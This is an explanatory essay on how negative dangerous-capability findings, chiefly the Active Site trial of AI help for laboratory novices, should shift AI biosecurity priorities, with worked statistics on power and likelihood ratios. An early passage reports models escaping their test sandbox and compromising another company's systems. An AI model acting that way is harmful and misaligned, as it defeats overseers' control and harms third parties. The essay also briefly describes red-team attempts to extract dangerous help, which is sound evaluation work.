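# How a Single Negative Capability Finding Should Change AI Safety Research Priorities

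## What is a negative capability finding, and which decisions depend on it?

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them, usually before release, for abilities that could contribute to serious harm. They test mostly for the ability to help people make biological or chemical weapons and the ability to break into computer networks. A *feared capability* is an ability that would make severe harm markedly more likely if an AI system had it. A *negative capability finding* is a study result that gives no evidence of a feared capability in the systems and conditions tested.

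These tests can also find that a model has a dangerous capability. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. Negative findings currently matter most in biology, where the question is less settled because a would-be attacker also needs materials, a laboratory and practical skills.

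CSIS calls a skill dangerous only if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Because constraints apply to particular actors, judging whether a skill is dangerous requires a *threat model*, a stated account of who would cause the harm, with what resources and by which steps. Developers differ considerably in how fully they provide one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares the published safety policies of twelve developers. Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert". Magic, a smaller company, describes an attacker with a talented undergraduate's grasp of computer science, three months and a million dollars of computing. Some of the others describe no attacker. A study of undergraduates in a teaching laboratory may provide useful evidence about Amazon's non-expert but almost none about a state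 weapons programme.

The relevant measure for most threat models is *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes expressing uplift as a ratio, performance with the AI system divided by performance without it. If 10% of people finish a task without a model and 20% finish it with one, the ratio is 2. It is worth checking how each source uses the word, because *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison.

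### The main forms of test

The easiest test to run is a question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on reading papers, interpreting figures and handling DNA sequences. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, which virologists wrote to test the practical knowledge needed to run a virology laboratory. Anyone with access can rerun such a test on a new model within hours. However, answering questions about cell culture doesn't demonstrate the ability to keep cells alive.

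Automated tasks test more directly what a model can do. The tester gives the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice server, and a program checks whether it succeeded. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what a system does in real use, because they favour short, cheap tasks that a computer can grade. Testers therefore don't know in advance whether a result will be too high or too low.

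In a red-team exercise, people, often specialists, act as adversaries and try to get dangerous help from the model. They can adapt as they go, which isn't possible with a fixed set of questions. Vaccaro and colleagues object that such exercises tend to stop once the model produces harmful text. An exercise that stops there doesn't show whether a user could have acted on the text or found the same information with a search engine.

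Only a controlled trial with people measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI system and compare the two groups' results. In one trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with ordinary internet search. Trials are slow and expensive, so researchers cannot easily rerun them for each new model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies; the median study had 110 participants. One interviewee warned that a study can cover only a few pathways to harm, and that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on the others.

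All of these tests depend on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools, training and practice used to get a model's best performance. A low score can mean a weak model or weak elicitation, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

### Four claims that sound alike

People use "the study found nothing" to make at least four different claims, and the claim tends to be stronger in the press release than in the paper. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

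The weakest claim is that *nobody observed the capability*. Suppose a team lets a model try 50 times to break into a practice server, and it fails every time. A model with a true success rate of 6% would still fail 50 times in a row about one time in twenty, so the team cannot comfortably rule out a rate of 5%. If the worry is an attacker who can try thousands of times, even a 1% rate may be too high, and ruling that out at the usual 95% confidence takes about 300 straight failures. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* generalizes this calculation, applies it to published evaluations, and concludes that several widely cited negative findings rested on too little data for the policy claims attached to them.

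A second claim, that *the difference was not statistically significant*, applies to comparisons. Suppose 40 novices try to grow a bacterium with a model's help and 40 try without it. Eight succeed in the first group and five in the second. A standard test gives a P value of about 0.36, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up by chance in roughly 36% of such trials if the model made no difference. The conventional threshold is 5% or less, so the result is "not significant". Yet the success rate with the model was 1.6 times the rate without it, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.6 to 4.5, so the model may have reduced the novices' chances of success or more than quadrupled them.

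*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists reading such a result as "no effect" among 25 common errors, because data that fit the hypothesis of no effect will usually fit many other hypotheses too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, even among people who teach statistics. Later sections use a finding of this type, the Active Site trial, as their running example. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which had 153 laboratory novices and an interval from 0.24 to 2.62 on its main outcome.

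A much more useful claim is that *the effect is smaller than a stated bound*. Suppose the team decides beforehand that only a doubling of novices' success would worry it, and recruits 400 people per group instead of 40. This time 52 succeed with the model and 50 without. The interval now runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, and a doubling lies well outside it. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to support any claim of safety with an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect falls within limits fixed in advance. A team that has already seen its interval can always choose a bound just beyond it. *Preregistration*, which means recording the hypothesis, the analysis or the planned response before the result is known, prevents this.

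The last claim is that *the capability is absent*. A spokesman would be making this claim if he read about the 800-person trial and announced that the model cannot help anyone grow the bacterium. His statement would cover experts, users with a year of practice, and software added to the model later, none of which the trial tested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can prove a lower bound on what a system can do but not an upper bound, because no known method shows that the testers got the best out of the system. This seems right about proof, but decision-makers rarely have proof of anything, and a failure still has some value as evidence.

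### Odds, power and the likelihood ratio

How much a failure is worth depends on how likely the failure was in the first place. If a study would probably have come out negative even with the danger present, a negative result should move nobody very far. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. In its odds form it reads

$$\text{odds after the result} = \text{odds before the result} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

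Odds are another way of writing a probability. A 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result if the capability exists, divided by its probability if the capability does not exist. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the closer the ratio is to zero, the more reassuring the result.

The ratio for a negative result depends on the study's power and its false-positive rate. *Power* is the probability that the study finds an effect of a given size if that effect exists. The *false-positive rate* is the probability that it finds an effect when there is none, which researchers conventionally set at 5%.

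A funder might think there is a 20% chance that a model doubles novices' success at growing the bacterium, and otherwise expect no effect. The trial with 40 people per group has only about 30% power to detect a doubling. It comes out negative 70% of the time if the doubling is real and 95% of the time if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.95, or 0.74. A negative result therefore lowers the funder's odds from 0.25 to 0.18, and the probability from 20% to 16%. With about 150 people per group, the power rises to 80% and the ratio falls to 0.20/0.95, or 0.21, so a negative result with the same headline would lower the probability to 5%.

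These figures account only for sampling error. They are calculated as if the task, the participants and the elicitation matched the threat, and any mismatch moves the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

The limit on false positives affects how much a negative finding shows. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a limit of 0.5% for new claims about AI, on the grounds that false alarms set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they keep the 5% limit and ask for at least 95% power. In the trial with 150 people per group, moving from the 5% limit to the stricter one cuts the power from 80% to about 50%. A negative result then leaves the funder with a roughly 12% chance that the capability exists, instead of 5%. The guidelines tell researchers to recruit more people to compensate.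 A team that adopts the strict limit without doing so will produce more negative findings, and each will be weaker evidence that the capability is absent.

### The decisions a result can feed

The most visible decision is whether to release a model. Many developers have published *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a developer or regulator has said in advance that new safeguards are due. A negative finding supports the argument that a model falls short of the threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers this a good argument for systems of low enough ability, but one that deserves less confidence as test results approach the threshold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that finding no risks through red-teaming does not imply that the risks are low. The stakes are highest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download,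 because, as Zhang stresses, the developer can never take them back.

The next decision is whether to build safeguards, such as filters on a model's answers or screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. Some safeguards take years to set up and protect against many models at once, so the case for building them depends only partly on what one model can do today.

The remaining decisions concern research. A foundation or laboratory must decide how much to spend on studying the threat and how much on better ways of measuring it, and an individual researcher must pick a topic. How a negative finding should change research priorities is mainly a question about these three choices, and the right response can differ from the right response for a release decision.

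A negative finding is more informative for release decisions than for research priorities, partly because the two concern different models. A release committee needs to know about the current model, while research that starts now will bear on models that appear in two or three years. A test of the current model gives only indirect evidence about those later models. It would therefore be consistent to release a model because of a negative finding and leave the biosecurity budget unchanged.

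Funders can also adjust budgets gradually, while a release committee has to say yes or no. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on designing such a trial, argues that uplift studies should give up formal hypothesis testing and describe how AI changes what people do, since regulators do not yet need a single unambiguous answer. That goes too far for release decisions, because a company with a published threshold does need one. The argument is more convincing for funders, since a record of where the novices got stuck may be a better guide to the next grant than the P value.

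A funder can also spend money on finding out more. The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning a result before making a decision instead of after. After the trial with 40 people per group, the funder still faces a 16% chance of a doubling and an interval that reaches 4.5. The finding may therefore strengthen the case for a bigger trial, even though it slightly weakens the case for work on the threat. A budget that combines the two under "AI and biology" would hide this difference.

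It also matters whether a decision can be reversed. *Option value* is the extra value of a choice that can still be changed when more is known. A funder can trim a grant this year and restore it the next, so a modest cut is less risky than an irrevocable release. Closing a whole programme is harder to reverse, because its specialists will take other jobs and may not come back. A single researcher's decision depends on how others respond to the same finding. If most researchers in a small field leave because of it, the work of those who stay may become more valuable, even though the threat now looks less likely.

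## What did the largest trial of AI help for laboratory novices find?

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring most virologists on written tests of practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI's model o3 beat 94% of experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a co-author's account of the Active Site trial published by METR (2026), an AI evaluation group. It was still unclear whether a beginner with such a model could do the work at a laboratory bench, so Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested this in the summer of 2025.

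Access to AI models made no detectable difference to how many novices completed the main set of tasks, though it probably helped a little with some of the individual tasks. Very few people in either group completed the full set, so the main result is much less precise than one would expect from a trial this large.

### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates in science and engineering. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet (the internet group) and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (the AI group). The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology.

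All participants took a four-hour course on using AI models before the assignment. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and attended 37 on average. They had the equipment and materials they needed but minimal instructions, so they had to work out for themselves which procedures to follow.

The trial's three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together they resemble the laboratory work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two tasks were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and an extra task in measuring RNA. The preregistered main outcome was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks, because someone who fails any one of them cannot build a virus from scratch.

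Participants knew whether they had an AI model, but the people who judged their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples, mixed those from the two groups and passed them on under code names. The internet group's devices blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. Of the 69 members of that group who answered a closing survey, four said they had used an AI tool anyway, though none of them often.

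The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. METR estimates that LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million and the Virology Capabilities Test about $0.4 million, and considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle to further trials than money. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large AI companies set up, was one of the funders and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The researchers say no funder had authority over the design.

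### The main result

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62, P = 0.76). The data are reasonably compatible with AI access cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by two and a half.

The numbers are so small that one or two people's luck can change the direction of the result. If two more members of the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been about 1.2 instead of 0.79, and the headline finding might have been a small benefit that was not statistically significant. Active Site's public summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, makes the same point.

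The same people also tended to succeed at more than one task. In the internet group, nine people produced the virus and 14 completed the DNA assembly. If success at these two tasks had been unrelated, only about two people would have managed both, yet five completed all three core tasks. Some novices were better at this work than others. A participant who scored one standard deviation above average on a test of nonverbal reasoning had nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture. The two groups had almost the same average scores, but when an outcome depends on nine people, the chance assignment of a few unusually able participants to one group can still change the result.

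### Results that point the other way

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks.

| Task | Internet group | AI group | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
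| Measuring RNA (extra) | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Cell culture provides the best evidence of a benefit. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average (interval 1 to 11 days). Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session or finished early, the difference in success rates was significant (P = 0.025).

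These figures warrant caution because the researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit and gives a P value roughly half that of the more common two-sided test. They also didn't correct for testing several tasks. Five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 23% of the time.

The AI group also tended to get further on tasks that people didn't finish. Active Site divides the tasks into 17 steps and reports that the AI group had the higher completion rate on 16 of them. Even in DNA assembly, where fewer members of the AI group succeeded, they were ahead until the final step. These 16 leads are weaker evidence than 16 independent results, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so a few persistent people can put their group ahead on several steps in a row. A statistical model that accounts for the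 order of the steps gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI access helped people progress.

The researchers then combined the five tasks in a single estimate. They used a model in which the effects of AI on the tasks are related, so the data on each task help to estimate the effect on the others. They estimated that AI access made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range to which the model assigns 95% probability) from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit is, by coincidence, the same as the one for the main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks.

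Active Site's best estimate of uplift for the average novice is a range of 0.69 to 2.4. This is separate from the wider interval for the main outcome, 0.24 to 2.62, which is based on the raw counts of four and five.

A modest benefit seems the most likely explanation for this pattern, although it is possible that there was no effect. The combined estimate was not in the registered plan, so it should carry less weight than a planned analysis with the same numbers.

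### Why so large a trial had so little power

Based on pilot simulations, the researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, far more than actually did. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference of that size with 90% power.

The trial's researchers expected 53% of the internet group to succeed at cell culture, and 55% did. They were far too optimistic about the other two core tasks. They expected 58.5% of the group to complete the DNA assembly, but only 18% did, and they expected 42% to produce the virus, but only 12% did. Parry, Williams and colleagues found in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most outside forecasters were also too optimistic about the novices.

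The plan also relied on AI being most useful in DNA assembly, where the researchers expected it to raise the success rate by 27 percentage points. Instead, this was the one task on which the AI group did slightly worse. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans attribute this result partly to wrong advice from the models.

Once the base rate had fallen to 6.6%, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. The researchers calculated afterwards that it had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (a success rate of about 12% in the AI group) and 73% power to detect a tripling (about 17%). If AI access had raised the success rate from 6.6% to 12%, the trial would probably have missed it.

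With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, a rate more than two and a half times as high, for the P value to fall below 0.05. The trial would have needed roughly 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as it had, to have a 90% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 given the internet group's success rate.

The paper states that the trial was underpowered. The researchers could hardly have known this beforehand, because biosecurity specialists disagreed widely about how much a novice could do in a laboratory. METR counts the baseline of novice performance among the trial's most useful results, because it will make the effect in any later trial easier to interpret.

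### Changes to the success criteria

The researchers changed several criteria after the trial had begun. On the second day they added an easier standard for the warm-up, because participants had to pass it before moving on and few were meeting the original standard. They also let anyone who hadn't met the easier standard by day 10 go on to the core tasks. Before the first DNA samples came in, they reduced the amount of DNA required for an intermediate milestone, because the supplied kits could not produce the original amount.

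The most important change came after the sessions had ended, when the researchers cut the quantity of virus that counted as success on the main outcome to a fifth of the original figure. They said participants had received too little DNA to make the original target realistic, and set the new one to match what their own staff could achieve. They also replaced the planned significance test with Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to very small counts.

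The researchers made all of these changes before unblinding, when the analysts learned who had been in which group, so it is unlikely that anyone chose a threshold to favour one side. The lower virus target applied to both groups and could only add successes, so under the original target the main comparison would have had as many successes or fewer. But the lower target also made the core tasks easier to complete than they were under the plan the researchers first registered.

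### Which claims the trial supports

The trial provides good evidence against a large absolute gain. The confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points fewer successes with AI to about 7 points more. The researchers had planned for a gain of nearly 22 points, which is far outside this interval.

The trial does not rule out a doubling of the success rate. Expressed as a ratio, the planned effect was 2.15, which is inside the interval that ends at 2.62. Doubling a rate of 6.6% adds less than seven percentage points, so the trial is somewhat reassuring about how many novices in a hundred would gain the ability, but much less so about how many times more novices would succeed.

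The researchers describe the likely uplift on an average task as modest, and the combined estimate supports them. But modest gains on each task can compound into a larger gain on the whole job. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely on each of three independent tasks, completing all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. The real figure would probably be lower, since the same people tended to succeed at everything.

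The researchers conclude that high benchmark scores may overstate how useful a model is to a beginner in the laboratory. The trial supports this fairly well, at least for these users and these models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn manual techniques more easily by watching than by reading. The trial doesn't show that AI models give novices no help in the laboratory, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

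The comparisons on individual tasks are less reliable than the randomization might suggest. Participants chose which tasks to attempt and when. They could start on the virus only after succeeding with the cells, and the RNA task became available more than halfway through the trial. The researchers therefore warn that they cannot cleanly separate AI's effect on any one task from the effects of timing, choice and earlier success.

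Other limitations come from differences between the trial and a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, kept the tasks separate and simplified the DNA assembly. Specialists generally consider the virus used in the trial easier to make than influenza. Completing every task would not show that a participant could set up a laboratory and make a dangerous virus alone. Nor could the results measure any help that AI might give with stages the trial left out, such as obtaining equipment.

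The researchers also caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate. Some members of the AI group hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded a photograph to one. More practised users, or users with software built around the models, might have done better. The trial gives only limited support for this, since the heaviest users were not significantly more successful at cell culture.

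METR stresses that the trial directly addressed only one threat model, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. The trial included no experts or teams, and it did not test whether AI can help design something new. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes another case, in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment and then has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. This would largely remove the manual difficulties that stopped most of the 153 novices, so their failure is weak evidence about whether a novice working this way would succeed.

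## How far should one negative result lower the probability of danger?

If a study would probably have found a danger and didn't, its result is evidence that the danger isn't there. Medical statisticians' standard warning that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is right about small studies but wrong as a general rule.

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when its result was merely not significant. They cited a review of 71 such trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, of which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between the treatments. They also described a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins that had 100 patients, although a sample-size calculation had suggested 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of reaching significance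 if the difference doctors cared about was real, yet the researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

With the usual 5% false-positive rate, the trial had about a 95% chance of a negative result whether or not the difference was real, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The slogan is literally true of that trial, because the result gave readers no reason to change their minds.

Counting results like this can be worse than ignoring them. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, in heart attack patients. Only five trials reached significance, which long delayed recognition of the drugs' value. The pooled trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. If the drugs had done nothing, chance would have produced about one significant trial in 24, so even five was a hint that they worked.

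The same mistake appears in current AI safety reports. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous influenza virus, using either a pre-launch version of Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The report cites the small sample and a significant outlier, which are reasons to draw no conclusion, but still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The participants also used only their assigned model, so comparing the groups cannot show whether either model helps more than an internet search.

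### Why a negative result has to count

The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong whenever a positive result would have been evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and probability, gives a historical example in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*. At a congressional hearing in February 1942, a questioner pointed out to Earl Warren, later governor of California, that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage. Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that a secret organisation was waiting to strike. But the lack of sabotage made such an organisation less probable, because although one might well wait, sabotage is even less likely if none exists.

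Yudkowsky states the general rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Let *D* be the claim that a model gives novices dangerous help, and let + and − be a positive and a negative study result. Then

$$P(D) = P(D \mid +)\,P(+) + P(D \mid -)\,P(-)$$

The right-hand side only splits the cases in which *D* is true into those with a positive result and those with a negative one. The probability before the study is therefore a weighted average of the two probabilities a person might hold afterwards. An average lies between the numbers that go into it, so if a positive result would raise the probability of danger, a negative one has to lower it. Rearranging the terms gives the sizes:

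$$\big[P(D) - P(D \mid -)\big]\,P(-) = \big[P(D \mid +) - P(D)\big]\,P(+)$$

The possible fall times its chance equals the possible rise times its chance.

Suppose a funder thinks *D* has a 30% chance of being true, and a study has 36% power and a 5% false-positive rate. A positive result has a 14% chance and would raise the funder's probability to 76%. A negative result has an 86% chance and would lower it to 22%. The fall is small because the funder already expected a negative result. With 90% power, a positive result would have a 31% chance and would raise the probability to 89%, while a negative result would lower it to 4%.

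Philosophers of science who measure evidence by the likelihood ratio often use the example of a missing fossil. Suppose the chance of finding a fossil intermediate between two species is 1% if they share an ancestor, and the chance of finding something that looks like one is 0.01% if they don't. Finding the fossil favours common ancestry by 100 to 1. Failing to find it counts against common ancestry, but only negligibly, because the likelihood ratio is 0.99. A single search can therefore provide very strong evidence in one direction and almost none in the other. Small uplift trials have the same asymmetry to a lesser degree.

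### From power to probability

The same arithmetic fits in one formula. A study misses a real effect with probability 1 − power, and when there is no effect it comes out negative with probability 1 − the false-positive rate. For a non-significant result, then,

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{1 - \text{power}}{1 - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

The Active Site trial shows how much the choice of power figure matters. The researchers planned for 90% power, which, with a 5% false-positive rate, gives a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.95, or 0.105. A funder who started at a 30% probability of danger would then end at 4%. After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated the power as 73% for an odds ratio of 3 and 36% for an odds ratio of 2. Those figures give likelihood ratios of 0.28 and 0.67, and the same funder would end at 11% or 22%.

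The planned effect, a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, is an odds ratio of about 2.9. The 90% and 73% power figures are therefore for almost the same relative effect, and they differ mainly because of the low success rate. A reader who used the registered plan's 90% would think the danger less than half as likely as a reader who used the recalculated 73%.

The false-positive rate matters much less here. Fisher's exact test, which the researchers used, is conservative with counts this small, so the true rate was probably below 5%. Replacing 5% with 2% does not change any of the three rounded answers.

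### Using the actual counts

The power formula uses only the fact that the result was non-significant, which could be true of very different outcomes. With five successes in the internet group, the result would have been non-significant even if the AI group had had 12. The AI group actually had four, which would seldom happen if AI tripled the odds of success, though 12 easily could.

A better method is to calculate how probable the exact counts are under each hypothesis. This requires a value for the internet group's true success rate, and treating the observed 6.6% as exact would be a serious mistake. If it were exact, a tripling of the odds should have produced about 13 successes in the AI group, and the observed four would favour no effect over a tripling by about 170 to 1. But the 6.6% is based on only five successes, so it is a poor guide to the true rate. A group with a true rate of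 3% would produce five or more successes about 8% of the time.

The remedy is to give each hypothesis the internet-group success rate that makes the full set of counts most probable. If AI has no effect, the best fit is 5.9% in both groups. If AI doubles the odds of success, it is 4.0% without AI and 7.7% with it, and if AI triples them, 3.1% and 8.7%. Nine participants succeeded, four of them in the AI group. We would expect about half of the nine to be in the AI group if AI had no effect, six if it doubled the odds, and six or seven if it tripled them. The observed counts are roughly 6 times as probable if AI has no effect as they are if it triples the odds, and 2.4 times as probable as they are if it doubles them.

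| Method | Odds ratio considered | Evidence against it | Starting from 30% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned power (90%) | about 2.9 | 9.5 to 1 | 4% | 14% |
| Recalculated power (73%) | 3 | 3.5 to 1 | 11% | 30% |
| Recalculated power (36%) | 2 | 1.5 to 1 | 22% | 50% |
| Actual counts | 3 | 6.1 to 1 | 7% | 20% |
| Actual counts | 2 | 2.4 to 1 | 15% | 39% |

The counts are more reassuring than the recalculated power because the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group. If the AI group had had 12 successes, the counts would have been less reassuring. The same calculation would have favoured a tripling over no effect by about 5 to 1, raising a funder's estimate from 30% to 68%, while the power formula would still have lowered it to 11%. Readers should therefore use the counts when a study publishes them. The power formula is most useful before a study, for judging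 how informative a negative result would be, or when a press release reports only "no significant difference".

Neither method provides much evidence about small effects. The counts favour no effect over an odds ratio of 1.5 by only about 1.5 to 1, which would lower a funder's probability of danger from 30% to 22%.

The rest of the trial's data also suggest some benefit from AI access. From their combined model of the five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI access made completing the core tasks 1.32 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability of some benefit. If the uncertainty is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 7% chance that AI access at least doubled the completion rate. One trial can therefore make a large effect less likely and a small one more likely, so how far it should lower "the probability of uplift" depends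 on how much uplift is meant.

### What forecasters did with the result

The calculations so far concern success in a laboratory. Funders and governments care more about outbreaks, and a survey by Parry and colleagues, of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives some direct evidence of how informed people changed their minds about that risk. Before the trial's results were known, they surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%.

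The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, while the virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The groups are so small that this ranking is only suggestive. But the virologists also expected the smallest relative benefit from AI. Their main error was overestimating how many beginners could do the work at all.

The researchers also asked for the probability that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the answers varied widely. The middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

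Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The trial may not account for all of that fall. By then the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, and their answers had moved closer together, as tends to happen. Three months of other news had passed as well. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best had the least reason to be surprised, yet they cut their median from 0.18% to 0.10%, proportionally more than the whole sample did. Only six of the 15 lowered their forecasts, so the larger cut may be due to chance.

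Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters about hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median outbreak forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. The forecasters expected much lower success rates, with a median forecast for the AI group of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

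An earlier survey gives some reason to treat such conditional forecasts with care. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. OpenAI's o3 turned out to have reached that level already. Yet when Parry and colleagues ran their first survey, after o3's release, the median was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different samples, so this doesn't prove that any expert failed to revise their estimate as predicted, but it suggests that people's predictions of how they would respond to a result are an uncertain guide to how they will respond.

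### Was a fall of a third too small?

A trial of laboratory skill can change only part of the estimated risk of an outbreak, because an outbreak requires much more than laboratory skill. This helps explain why the forecasters' median estimate fell by only a tenth of a percentage point when the trial found that AI access did not increase the success rate. They had expected it to more than double the rate.

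Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, provides a way to check. Righetti, who is also a senior author of the trial, models attacks by individuals or very small groups with six quantities:

- how many people there are with a given level of training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share would be caught or stopped
- what share would try in a given year
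- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people would then die

The Active Site trial bears directly on the second quantity and hardly at all on the others.

Righetti estimates the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15%. If AI systems enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan the operation, he estimates the chance would rise to about 1.0%. The total risk grows only about sevenfold, even though the share of graduates with the necessary skill grows elevenfold, from 1% to 11%, and their willingness to try doubles. This is because much of the original risk comes from biologists with doctorates, who are fewer but already capable, and whose ability only doubles. The estimates are very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher figure. Six experts and five superforecasters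 who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

An odds ratio of 3 in the Active Site trial would have meant a success rate of about 17%, a gain of nearly 11 percentage points, which is close to Righetti's threshold. The match is loose, since the trial used an easier virus and didn't test operational planning, but it allows a rough calculation. Someone who gave a 30% chance that models had crossed the threshold would put the yearly risk at

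$$0.15\% + 0.30 \times (1.0\% - 0.15\%) \approx 0.41\%$$

The trial lowers the initial 30% to 11% by the power formula, or to 7% by the actual counts. The risk then falls by 40% to 50%, to 0.24% or 0.21%. Someone who started at 10% would lower the risk by 25% to 30%. The forecasters lowered it by a third, which is between these two ranges.

The probability should fall by less than calculated, for several reasons. The survey's definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents, and many possible attackers are trained scientists or states. The trial provides little evidence about those risks, and they add the same amount to the probability before and after the result. The forecast was also for 2028, when people will be using much newer models than the novices had. Finally, the calculation relies on the power figures alone, but a study can miss a real ability for reasons they don't measure.

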